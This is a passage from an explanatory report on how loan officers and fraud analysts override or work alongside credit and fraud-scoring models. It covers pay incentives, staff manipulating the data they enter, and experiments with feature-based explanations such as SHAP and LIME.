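That 61% is a share of approved loans, not an override rate for all applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the model recommends approving 200 and rejecting 800. Officers approve 195 of the first group and 305 of the second. Low-side overrides then make up 305 of the 500 approved loans, or 61%, but the low-side override rate is 305 out of 800, or 38%. If the model had recommended rejecting 2,800 people and officers had approved the same 305, the rate would be 11% and the share would still be 61%. The company did not keep the rejected applications, so Chen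 and colleagues could not calculate the rate. They report that officers rarely refuse applicants whom the model would approve.

Yanting Chen and co-authors, in the *Journal of Banking and Finance*, studied another lender, where officers departed from the model much less. The algorithm's decision stood unless an officer changed it, and officers made only modest adjustments. At the Zhejiang company, by contrast, an officer has to decide every case, and management wanted more approvals.

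### How the researchers calculated the officers' contribution

Chen and colleagues calculated profit from the present value of payments, as in the car-loan study. They could do this directly for the loans the officers made, but for the model they had to estimate what would have happened under the loan terms it recommended.

Let k be the model's recommended limit divided by the officer's limit. The researchers assume that on the model's terms the customer would have borrowed k times as much and repaid k times as much principal on the same dates, with interest at the model's rate. Where the model recommended rejection, they use the average rate on loans approved in the previous month, reasoning that the company would have lent the money to somebody else. The officer's contribution, as a percentage of the amount borrowed, is

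D = 100 × (officer's profit − model's estimated profit) / amount borrowed.

In the paper's example, the model recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approves 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrows 100,000, which earns the company 5,933. Since k is one half, the model's hypothetical loan is 50,000, with an estimated profit of 3,491. The difference is 2,442, so D is 2.44%.

The model's loan would have earned more per yuan lent, 7.0% against 5.9%. The officer's loan earned more in total only because the customer borrowed twice as much, so D favors larger loans. Across the sample, differences in loan size alone explained about 37% of the variation in D. Adding differences in interest rate, term and approval raised that only to about 42%.

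The average D was 0.209%, or 209 yuan for every 100,000 borrowed, with a standard deviation of 6.16%. The officers' decisions raised the estimated profit on 57% of loans and lowered it or left it unchanged on the rest.

Whether the average is positive or negative depends on the interest rates assumed for borrowers the model recommended rejecting. The December 2025 draft used the model's own, higher rates and found an average of −0.495% across the same number of loans. The April 2026 version used the previous month's average rate instead, which lowered the model's estimated profit and put the officers ahead. The newer assumption is more realistic, because many of those borrowers might have refused the higher rates. Still, since the result changes with this assumption, it does not show whether the officers were worth employing, and neither figure subtracts their pay.

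### When a borrower defaults

Liu, who had earlier studied loan officers at another Chinese lender, raised a more serious problem in a May 2026 discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The paper's calculation assumes that a borrower would have been equally likely to default under the terms the model recommended. Liu called this assumption the "most troubling" because it implies that the model's recommendations contain no extra information about default.

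Suppose the model recommends rejecting an applicant but lists a limit of 100,000 yuan. An officer approves 100,000, and the applicant borrows it all but repays only 40,000. The officer's loan loses about 60,000. The model's hypothetical loan is assumed to have the same repayments, so it also loses about 60,000, and D is close to zero. Rejecting the applicant would have avoided the loss, so D makes a costly override look almost harmless. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans in the study. Liu adds that a larger or longer loan may itself cause a default, which the calculation would then count against both the officer and the model.

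The assumption can also be unfair to the officers. If a customer draws the full limit and repays in equal monthly instalments, the average terms imply payments of about 8,700 yuan a month under the model and 7,600 under the officers. The officers' loans are larger, but their monthly payments are smaller because the rate is lower and the term is longer. Some customers who kept up with the officers' instalments might have missed the model's.

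To test the assumption, Chen and colleagues repeated their main analysis with the 15,513 loans that had not defaulted and still found most of the patterns described below. But this check leaves out the loans that defaulted, where a bad override does the most damage. Liu suggested estimating how the chance of default changes with a loan's size, rate and term, or using the model's own risk score.

### When officers did better and worse

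Chen and colleagues were more interested in why D varied so much than in its average. They argue that errors in estimating the model's profit should not bias this part of the analysis, because the errors are unlikely to be related to things like an officer's home province, but Liu is less sure of this.

The table gives the estimated change in D, in percentage points, when each factor is present. The estimates allow for differences between months, industries and individual officers. The last two columns split the year at 1 July, when the company changed how it evaluated officers.

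| What the researchers observed | Whole year | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written comment | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Family support for the borrower | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
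| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote region | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind on approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested documents already processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval at peak hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Approval around a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

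The researchers treat the first five rows as signs of soft information. On a loan of 100,000 yuan, a note about family support was associated with about 460 yuan more profit relative to the model's recommendation. This agrees with the slider trial, in which suppliers seemed to use what they had heard about their customers. But the data include only approved loans, and Liu points out that officers may approve applicants when they hear something encouraging and refuse them otherwise. The estimates would then partly reflect which applicants got loans, and would probably overstate how useful soft information was.

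The next three rows concern agency problems. D was one point lower when the officer and borrower came from the same province, which suggests favouritism. Loan officers also have to assess the customer officers, but they visit remote regions less often and so have less chance to catch poor work there. To create competition, the company displayed each loan officer's number of approvals on a large screen in their meeting room. Officers did worse when their count for the day was below the median for the same hours of the previous week. Chen and colleagues attribute this to pressure to catch up, though an officer could also fall behind because that day's applications were difficult.

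The researchers classify the next two rows of the table as algorithm aversion, which their slides illustrate with the quote "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." The largest effect in the table is for borrowers with loans from other lenders, where the researchers expect the model to have an advantage. But their December draft treated such loans as a sign of a complex application, which officers might find hard to assess. The data are consistent with either explanation, because an officer who trusts the model can still struggle to assess a borrower's other debts.

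Requests for documents are also ambiguous, because an officer who asks for bank statements the model has already processed may distrust the model or may be checking something odd that came up in the meeting. Officers made these requests less often for referred borrowers and when their notes recorded soft information, so they may have asked for documents when they had little other information. When Chen and colleagues included all twelve factors at once, the effect shrank from −0.48 to −0.20 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

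Other checks weakened more of the findings. In one, the researchers assumed that customers would have borrowed the same amount on the model's terms, up to the model's limit. This removes much of the gain in D that comes from officers lending more. All three agency effects remained, but only two of the five soft-information effects did, and the effects of peak hours and holidays disappeared. In a separate analysis of the logarithm of profit, the effect of sharing a province was zero. The findings on lagging officers, remote regions and borrowers with other loans held up in every check.

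These twelve factors would not help much in predicting whether a particular override will turn out well. Together, even with the adjustments for month, industry and officer, they explain only about 3% of the variation in D.

### Busy and tired staff

The estimates for peak hours and holidays are small, but an earlier American study found stronger signs that distraction harms judgement. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) examined 49,680 loans made between 2005 and 2008 by a large credit union, a lender owned by its members. Automated guidelines recommended rejecting applicants with low credit scores or high debts, and officers could override these recommendations if they recorded why.

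Campbell and colleagues measured soft information by the share of words and phrases such as "family", "job" and "I think" in the staff's notes on each borrower. Normally, a rise of one standard deviation in this share went with a 0.26 percentage point lower chance that the credit union would write off the loan, from an average of 2.21%. When officers approved loans after 4 pm on a Friday or on a Saturday, the same rise went with a chance about 0.8 points higher. On officers' busiest days, more soft information also went with more missed payments.

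Distraction had little effect on officers' use of credit scores and debt ratios. Campbell and colleagues explain that officers can read a number quickly but need to think about a story of a lost job or a divorce. Being busy therefore most impaired their use of soft information, which is the main reason for having an officer. Officers who had worked at the credit union for a long time coped better with distraction.

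Soft information was also associated with worse loans when the officer had started out in sales, and when the officer and borrower were both men. Long service did not help in either case. The researchers suggest that former salespeople notice encouraging details, and that men trust other men's stories too readily.

To test whether the effects arose because difficult borrowers went to particular officers or applied at particular times, Campbell and colleagues looked at loans from the call centre, where customers reached officers at random. Several of the effects remained in this much smaller sample. The credit union did not penalise officers for bad loans, and it paid bonuses for good customer relationships and well-explained decisions, so the results may not apply to lenders that penalise officers for bad loans.

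Tired staff may also refuse too many people, which a study of approved loans cannot detect. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied 26,501 requests from a bank's business customers to change the terms of loans they were struggling to repay. Thirty credit officers decided these requests, while the bank's algorithm handled simpler ones. For a typical request, the approval rate was 36% before 11 am and about four percentage points lower between noon and 2 pm. It recovered by mid-afternoon and dropped again after 5 pm. The bank's system set the order of the cases, so officers could not leave the hard ones until later.

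Baer and Schnall estimated that the bank would have received another $509,023 from that month's decisions if officers had approved requests at the morning rate all day. The estimate assumes that easier terms cause customers to repay. Customers whose requests the officers approved did repay more often, but the officers may have chosen them for good reasons missing from the bank's data. The evidence for the pattern in approvals over the day is stronger than the evidence for the estimated cost, although the bank did not record when officers took breaks.

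### Judging officers by defaults as well as numbers

Until July 2024, the Zhejiang company had no formal policy for evaluating loan officers. Officers received a salary and a bonus, and the number of loans they approved was a critical measure of their performance. From 1 July, its evaluations gave equal weight to that number and to the default rate on the loans each officer had approved in the previous 12 months.

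Soft information became more useful after the change. The gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the gain from comments on business prospects also grew, though that increase is less certain. Two agency problems shrank. The loss when officer and borrower shared a province fell from 1.57 points to 0.31. An officer who does a favour for someone from home now has reason to worry about whether that person will repay. The loss associated with remote regions fell from 0.88 to 0.20.

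But the loss among officers who were behind on approvals grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points. The number of loans still counted for half the evaluation, so officers who slowed down to avoid defaults could fall behind on that half. The effects that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion also grew, and the loss from approvals at peak hours rose from zero to 0.60 points. The holiday effect looked larger too, but that difference could be chance. The researchers suggest that worrying about quality made each decision more demanding. Officers responsible for defaults may also trust their own checks more than the model's.

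The new policy may not have caused these changes. It applied to every officer on the same day, so there is no control group. The officers, all hired since mid-2023, were also gaining experience, and the mix of applicants may have changed. The study left out loans that were still running when the researchers collected the data, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year. The later loans that remained may have been unusually short or repaid early.

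D also cannot show whether the policy achieved its most obvious aim, reducing defaults. If officers avoided defaults by making smaller or cheaper loans, D would be calculated as if those borrowers would also have repaid on the model's terms, and the prevented defaults would not be counted. The company could have learned more by moving a random half of its officers to the new evaluation in July and the rest six months later, then comparing actual defaults. Researchers have run pay experiments of this kind with loan officers at other lenders.

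## Loan officers' pay and the scores they produce

At the lenders described so far, employees could override the model's recommendation, and the lender could later see how the loan turned out. A bank that distrusts its staff can forbid overrides, but staff usually still enter the customer's income, expenses and debts, and they can turn a rejection into an approval by changing those figures. The bank's records then show that the employee followed the model. Whether staff do this depends partly on what the bank pays them for.

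### Five attempts in thirteen minutes

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, found staff doing this at a major European bank that allowed no overrides. Their earlier working paper, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), covers 242,011 consumer loan applications handled by 5,634 loan officers at more than 1,000 branches between May 2008 and June 2010. Of these applications, 116,969 became loans.

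The bank's system rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only hard information such as an external credit score, account history, income and debts. It automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. The officer could then change an entry and request a new rating, and one application went through 69 attempts. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. A separate risk-management system stored every attempt, but officers generally did not know this and the bank had rarely looked at the data.

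At 4:03 pm on 4 May 2009, an officer entered an application for 4,000 euros from a customer with debts of 23,000 euros and a monthly income of 1,900. The rating was 12, one step short of the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to 1,950, which did not change the rating, and then cut the debts to 10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then rejected the application by hand and changed the debts to 19,000, which gave a 12 again. At 4:16 the officer put the debts back to 10,000 and booked the loan. An officer who was only correcting a typing error would have had no reason to return to 10,000.

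Officers at this bank could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. They received a fee for each loan, and a slightly larger one if the customer had a better rating. The average fee was about 20 times the extra amount for a rating one step better, so officers gained most from getting the applicant past the cut-off. The bank also ranked its officers against each other every week.

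In January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The extra attempts shifted towards applications just short of the new cut-off. The average number of attempts rose from 1.93 to 2.76 for applications that first received a 12, which had been good enough before but was now one step short. It fell from 3.23 to 2.73 for applications that first received a 15, which had been one step short and was now four steps short.

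About 16% of the applications that failed at the first attempt (roughly 5,600 of 35,400) had passed by the last. Only 0.4% of those that passed at first ended up failing. The improvement came from the part of the rating that used income, expenses, assets and debts. The parts that officers could not easily influence, such as the external credit score, hardly changed.

### Corrections and manipulation

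Some of these changes may have been honest. Officers have a reason to look for mistakes when they see a rejection but not when they see an approval, so even truthful corrections would mostly help customers who had initially been rejected. But if the corrections were truthful, these customers' final ratings should have been as reliable as anyone else's.

Berg and colleagues found that, at the cut-off, loans that took more than two attempts defaulted more often than loans that took one or two. Under the old cut-off of 14, among loans with a final rating of exactly 14, 12.15% of those that took more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of the rest. Under the new cut-off, the figures for loans with a final rating of 11 were 10.11% and 7.83%. For loans two steps better than the cut-off, the number of attempts made almost no difference.

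Customers whom officers had moved just above the cutoff were probably among the riskiest with that rating, which could explain part of the gap even if every change was accurate. But defaults were also higher when officers had made the changes quickly, and when they had reduced the customer's recorded debts or expenses. An officer can leave out a debt, but needs a document to prove extra income. The bank checked only a random sample of files, and only after making the loans.

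The 2020 version of the study estimates that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity, its profit relative to shareholders' capital, by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year, presumably because they were short of their targets.

Each manipulated approval works like a low-side override, but the bank counts it as agreement with the model. A bank could report an override rate of zero while its staff approved many people the model would have rejected. The false figures may also harm later models. If a customer with 19,000 euros of debt defaults and the file records 10,000, a model fitted to such files will overestimate the risk of modest debts, and honest applicants will get worse ratings. Banks could detect much of this manipulation by storing every scoring attempt and checking files in which debts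 shrank within minutes of a rejection.

Volume pay can also change lending when nobody enters false data, as commission seems to have done with the car-loan underwriters. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a large American bank that switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Officers paid by volume made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. In a 2016 revision, Agarwal and Ben-David found that the bank's credit standards had not changed, but that with officers looking for borrowers, the bank gave more weight to hard information and approved many applications it would previously have rejected.

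Paying loan officers by loan volume rewards them for finding reasons to approve applicants. It makes mistaken low-side overrides (approving applicants who score below the cutoff) likely, and it discourages high-side overrides (rejecting applicants who score above it) even when the officer knows something worrying about the applicant.

### Three ways to pay for six decisions

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) compared pay schemes in an experiment with 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who typically had ten years' experience. The officers judged real past applications for unsecured small-business loans. The researchers already knew how the loans had turned out, so they could pay officers for the results immediately. The officers did not meet the applicants and had no model to advise them, so the experiment shows how pay affects judgement but gives only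 indirect evidence about overrides.

In each session, officers judged six files under a randomly assigned pay scheme. Four of the applicants had repaid their loans, one had defaulted, and the lender had turned one down. The officers did not know this mix. The table shows what they earned per decision, in rupees, and what two simple strategies would have earned over a whole session. The rejected applicant counts as a bad loan.

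| Scheme | Approved loan is repaid | Approved loan defaults | Officer declines | Total for approving all six | Total for judging all six correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Penalty for default | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |

Under the volume bonus, perfect judgement would have cost an officer 40 rupees. The schemes also imply different break-even points. If p is the probability that the applicant repays, approving pays better than declining under the weak scheme when

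20p > 10,

so when p is above 50%. Under the penalty scheme, approving pays better when

50p − 100(1 − p) > 0,

so when p is above 67%. Under the volume bonus it always pays better.

Cole and colleagues report that officers approved 71% of files under the weak scheme and about eight percentage points more under the volume bonus, which raised approvals of both good and bad loans. The penalty scheme reduced approvals by less than four points overall, but it made officers 11 points less likely to approve a loan that had defaulted. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, on a median loan of about $6,400. These officers had become better at telling good loans from bad ones, since they would have refused many more good loans if they had only become more cautious.

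Officers on the penalty scheme also read more of each file. In sessions where officers had to pay three rupees for each section beyond the basic ones, the scheme led them to open about one extra section, compared with an average of four. Officers on the volume bonus did not read noticeably less than those on the weak scheme, and they still declined some applications, although each refusal cost them money. Cole and colleagues suggest that these officers cared about their reputations.

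The officers also scored each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. These scores did not affect their pay, and the researchers told the officers that session staff would never review the scores. Even so, officers on the volume bonus scored the same applicants higher. The paper reports an increase of up to 0.16 standard deviations in its results and 0.3 in its introduction. Officers may have missed warning signs, wanted their scores to match their approvals, or persuaded themselves that the loans they wanted to make were good.

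Any of these would be a problem for a bank that feeds its staff's assessments into a model. Loans made by officers paid by loan volume would be worse but look safer on paper, even if no officer had knowingly lied.

### Penalties and delays

A 100-rupee penalty against a 50-rupee reward is mild compared with what a bank stands to lose. The bank in the earlier example needed a repayment probability above 94%. An officer earning a 50-rupee reward would have the same break-even point only if the penalty were about 783 rupees. Few employees would accept such a contract, and fewer could pay if several loans went bad. Even an officer whose pay depends on defaults will therefore usually lose less from them, relative to the reward, than the bank does.

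Banks can partly close this gap with clawbacks, which take back money an employee has already received. Cole and colleagues imitated a clawback by giving some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which they could lose by making bad decisions. These officers seemed to read slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance, and their lending was not appreciably more profitable. In a real bank, officers' fear of losing their jobs may matter more than the bonus.

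Heavier penalties could cause the opposite error, because wrong refusals stay hidden and an anxious officer can stay safe by refusing. Where a model makes the recommendation, default penalties reward careful checking but also make mistaken high-side overrides likely. They give staff little reason to overturn a wrong rejection by the rules, like the German couple's, because agreeing with it carries no risk. The Indian officers were rarely overcautious in this way, but they were deciding hypothetical loans for small sums.

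Banks also have to wait to see who repays. Cole and colleagues tested the effect of delay by paying some officers after 90 days. In the sessions where reading cost money, officers opened 1.2 more sections under the penalty scheme with immediate payment than under the weak scheme with immediate payment. When the penalty scheme paid after 90 days, they opened about 0.5 fewer sections than under that same baseline. The paper's introduction describes a smaller effect of delay, a fall of 5% to 14% in measures of effort, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

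Delaying a bonus weakened its effect whether it rewarded loan volume or good judgement. Officers on a delayed volume bonus still approved many loans, but those loans were more profitable than the ones approved under an immediate volume bonus. Deferred pay may therefore be useful at a bank that insists on paying for volume, but at a bank that already pays for good judgement, it gives staff less reason to read the loan file. An officer who has not read the file will probably accept the model's recommendation, so the most likely mistake is failing to override a wrong approval or a wrong rejection.

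Real delays are often much longer than 90 days. At the Zhejiang lender, the evaluation that Chen and colleagues studied from July 2024 counted defaults over the previous 12 months.

### Committees that knew a score was coming

BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, already paid staff for both loan volume and repayment. A loan officer visited each applicant's business and estimated its finances, for instance by counting a restaurant's lunch tables and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decided whether to lend and how much. If undecided, the committee could send the officer back for more information or pass the case to a regional manager.

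Committee members' bonuses depended on the branch's loans, regardless of who approved them. Committees could therefore leave difficult cases to a regional manager, whose base wage was four to eight times a loan officer's, without losing any bonus. The bonus rewarded good loans but not the work of deciding on them, which is a weakness in a scheme that otherwise looks well aligned with the bank's interests.

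Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested whether a credit score would change how these committees worked. The score estimated the applicant's risk of default from information already in the file. Over four months at eight branches, with pay the same throughout, the researchers randomly divided 1,421 applications into three groups. Committees saw no score for the first group and saw the score from the start for the second. For the third, they had to make a provisional decision first, knowing that they would see the score immediately afterwards.

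Without a score, committees reached a decision on 89% of applications and spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each. Across the two groups that had scores, the share decided was 4.6 percentage points higher, which cut the number of undecided cases by about 42% and saved regional managers and officers some work. Committees with scores also spent 0.76 minutes longer on each application, an increase of 16%. The extra time went mainly to difficult cases, such as larger loans.

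Most of the improvement came before committees had seen the score. Committees in the third group reached a provisional decision on a share of applications 3.9 percentage points higher than committees with no score, and a final decision on a share 5.2 points higher. They almost never changed a provisional decision afterwards. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mostly as an incentive. Committee members may have wanted their judgement to compare well with the score, or felt safer deciding because a score would help to justify a loan that went bad. But the committees with no score did not have to make a provisional decision, and being asked for one may have encouraged committees to decide.

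The effect on loan quality is less certain. Default rates did not differ clearly between the three groups. The gap in decisions disappeared by the third month, perhaps because committees had learned to guess the score from the file, so the comparison may understate the effect of scores. Compared with eight similar branches, the eight trial branches had estimated default rates 1.2 percentage points lower and returns 1.5 points higher during the trial, but both results were only weakly significant.

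BancaMia's score used information that loan officers collected, including their impression of how well organised a business was. Officers could have inflated the score, much as the European officers did. It predicted defaults about as well during the trial as before, which suggests that they did not. But loans did not require a minimum score. If the bank had later set one and kept rewarding volume, officers would have had a reason to inflate scores.

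### How much aligned pay can do

The Indian experiment supports the case for aligned pay, meaning pay that rises and falls with the bank's gains and losses, but it also suggests that a bank's choice of staff matters at least as much. Under the weak scheme, an officer at the 75th percentile of effort read 45% more sections than one at the 25th percentile. Switching to the penalty scheme raised reading by only 23%. Across the experiment, officers were right about 64% of files, while approving every file would have been right about 67% of the time. Their lending was still profitable, but a bonus cannot make up for information missing from the file.

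Staff can also become more honest when colleagues check their work. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a commercial bank that regularly reassigned borrowers to new loan officers. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower wrote more accurate reports with more bad news in them, because admitting a problem would harm them less than having a successor find it. Similarly, committees at BancaMia worked harder when they expected a score to appear beside their decision.

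The quality of the model matters too. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Luong, Kumar and Lang (2020) ran an economic experiment in which people reviewed loan applications with help from a machine-learning model. The abstract describes them as "financially incentivized participants", not as bank staff. Under the right conditions, people and the model together did better than either alone. Profits rose most when an accurate model was combined with well-designed organisational practices. When the model was not accurate enough, people did better without it. A bank that improves its incentives but gives staff a poor model may therefore still get worse decisions.

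Pay that depends on repayment can discourage staff from checking for problems that do not affect repayment. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of default. The participants were online, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others could earn a dollar, depending on whether the loan was repaid.

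When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white people, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it was more profitable. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to look at the predictions and avoid the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because the avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. The stakes were tiny and the participants had no careers at the lender to protect, so bank staff may behave differently. Still, the bonuses gave participants the same interest in repayment as the lender, but made them less likely to look for evidence of discrimination, for which a bank can be legally liable.

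## Showing staff the model's reasons: microloan evaluators and fraud analysts

Chan's participants could use an AI's explanations to find out whether it was discriminating. Employers more often show staff a model's reasons to help them notice when it is wrong. An employee who can see why the software flagged a payment may realise the reason is poor. Researchers have tested this with microloan evaluators and with analysts who review an online retailer's card payments. The loan evaluators made better decisions under some conditions, while the fraud analysts grew more confident but did no better.

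### What an explanation contains

Suppose a payment of 4,000 euros to a new account at two in the morning gets a fraud score of 80 out of 100, when the average payment gets 10. A feature-based explanation lists the facts that moved the score, called features, and how many points each one added or removed. The analyst might see "new recipient, +45" and "sent at night, +25".

One way to calculate these numbers is with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The software works out what the score would be if the model knew only some of the facts. Say it is 40 with only the new recipient, 20 with only the hour, and 80 with both. The new recipient adds 30 points if it comes first (from 10 to 40) and 60 if it comes second (from 20 to 80). Its Shapley value is the average,

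(30 + 60) / 2 = 45.

The hour adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 25. The two features' values add up to 70, the full difference between 10 and 80.

With more facts, the method averages over every order in which they could be added. A model with 111 features has more than 10³³ possible feature combinations, so programs such as SHAP use shortcuts. LIME, another method, makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the payment, has the model score each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. TreeInterpreter works only on models built from decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions. It credits each fact with the change in the score at the questions that use it.

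These methods can give different reasons for the same score. Even Shapley values depend on what the software substitutes for a fact it treats as unknown. The substitute could be zero, an average or a value from another payment. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the method that differ in this choice.

All these explanations describe the model's score and add no new information about the payment. If the customer is buying a used car from a seller abroad, that will not be on the list. The list can also hide how facts combine to affect the score. In the example, neither fact alone would take the score above 40, but an analyst who sees only +45 and +25 cannot tell that.

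### Better-chosen overrides of a lending algorithm

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested explanations in a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators made their own decision, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Across four conditions, they had either limited or rich information about the applicant and saw the recommendation either with or without the algorithm's reasons.

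The final decisions were better than those of people alone or the algorithm alone. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, adds that this held for both approvals and refusals. Seeing the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working with it when evaluators had rich information and reduced the benefit when they had limited information. Neither the abstract nor Lu's page gives the number of evaluators or loans, or the size of any effect.

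In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that the reasons made evaluators' overrides more selective but not much more frequent. In the formula for the net gain from overrides, N(2q − 1), the share of overrides that correct an error (q) rises while the number of overrides (N) stays about the same. If staff make 100 overrides and q rises from 55% to 65%, the net gain triples, from 10 correct decisions to 30.

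Evaluators benefited most when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. For example, it might recommend rejecting an applicant even though the facts it weighted most heavily include a high income and a record of paying on time. Wang and colleagues found that these contradictions prompted evaluators to disagree and helped them do so in the right cases. A contradiction is evidence that the algorithm may have made a mistake with that particular applicant. Evaluators also disagreed more when they and the algorithm made decisions in different ways, but that did not improve the results. An evaluator who generally gives income more weight than the algorithm does will override it often, without any special reason to be right.

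Too much disagreement made decisions worse. According to Lu, the main improvement was that fewer qualified borrowers were rejected, while risky approvals did not rise significantly. This suggests that many of the useful corrections were low-side overrides, in which staff approve applicants the model would reject.

Making evaluators decide before they saw the recommendation may also have helped, because they could then compare their own view with the algorithm's. All the evaluators worked in this order, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it mattered. Some committees at BancaMia also decided provisionally before seeing a score, and they almost never changed their minds afterwards.

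### Twelve facts or about seventy

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They too varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators working with the algorithm had fewer defaults than the algorithm alone only when they had both extensive information and the algorithm's reasons.

*Better together* (2025), a news article from Lu's business school, the W. P. Carey School of Business at Arizona State University, gives figures for how much information the evaluators saw. Those with limited information saw 12 common facts, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. Those with extensive information saw about 60 more, many of which loan officers rarely see. The additional facts included spending on alcohol, tobacco and online games, and how often the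 applicant visited malls, cinemas, hospitals or schools.

Before the company used AI, nearly 12.8% of its loans defaulted. With the larger set of facts, the default rate was 10.6% for evaluators alone, 5.2% for the algorithm alone, and 3.1% for evaluators who saw the algorithm's recommendation and reasons. The algorithm alone is the better baseline for judging the effect of the explanations, because the evaluators working alone saw neither the recommendation nor the reasons. Against that baseline, the default rate was 2.1 percentage points lower, or about 40% fewer defaults.

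Whether that makes the lender more money depends on how many loans it gives up, and the article does not report approval rates. Suppose a microloan earns 20 if the borrower repays and loses 60 if not. At a default rate of 5.2%, the average profit per loan is

0.948 × 20 − 0.052 × 60 = 15.84.

At 3.1%, it is 17.52. The lender therefore gains from the lower default rate only if evaluators approve at least 90% as many loans as the algorithm would. The article also gives no sample size, so the four default rates could be less precise than they look.

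Lu and Zhang explain the result with the psychological theory that people think either quickly and by habit or slowly and carefully. They argue that a large file and a set of reasons together pushed evaluators to think carefully and to connect facts the algorithm had highlighted with others that had been overlooked. For example, an algorithm might mark down an applicant for frequent hospital visits, and an evaluator might notice that the visits fall on every working day and conclude that the applicant works there. An evaluator with only 12 facts can make fewer such connections. An evaluator with 70 facts but no reasons may not know where to start. The loan officers in Liu's study similarly used only a fraction of the useful variables in their files.

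Explanations also seem to have reduced a gender gap. The algorithm treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. Lu says that evaluators who saw the model's reasons reconsidered and tended to reduce this bias. But in another microlending study described on Lu's page, by Lu, Hu and colleagues, human evaluators favoured women. The smaller gap could therefore come partly from one bias offsetting another, although Lu and Zhang report that accuracy also improved.

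The researchers all worked at universities, with Wang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas, Peking University and Arizona State University. The more detailed public accounts of both experiments come from Lu or Lu's university, which has an interest in presenting the work favourably.

### Three fraud analysts and 1,300 payments

The fraud experiments are much better documented. For *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with an online retailer whose model automatically accepted low-scoring payments and declined high-scoring ones. Fraud analysts decided the cases in between. Six of the seven researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

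Three professional analysts, all experienced users of the retailer's system, reviewed 1,300 of these uncertain payments, chosen so that about half were fraudulent. For the first 200, they saw only the payment's details and history. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. The explanation listed the six facts that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it.

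The first four columns of figures come from the study. The last is a recalculation for a sample in which 15% of payments are fraudulent, the true rate among the payments these analysts review.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine payments declined | Seconds per payment | Accuracy if 15% were fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 77.0% |
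| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | 72.1% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 80.5% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 78.1% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 79.5% |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that the score made analysts faster but less accurate. With the score alone they were right 51% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Accuracy was higher with explanations, but still below the 62% that analysts managed with no help from the model. The differences between explanations and the score alone were small enough to be chance. (A later paper by some of the same researchers describes them as statistically significant, which the 2021 results do not support.)

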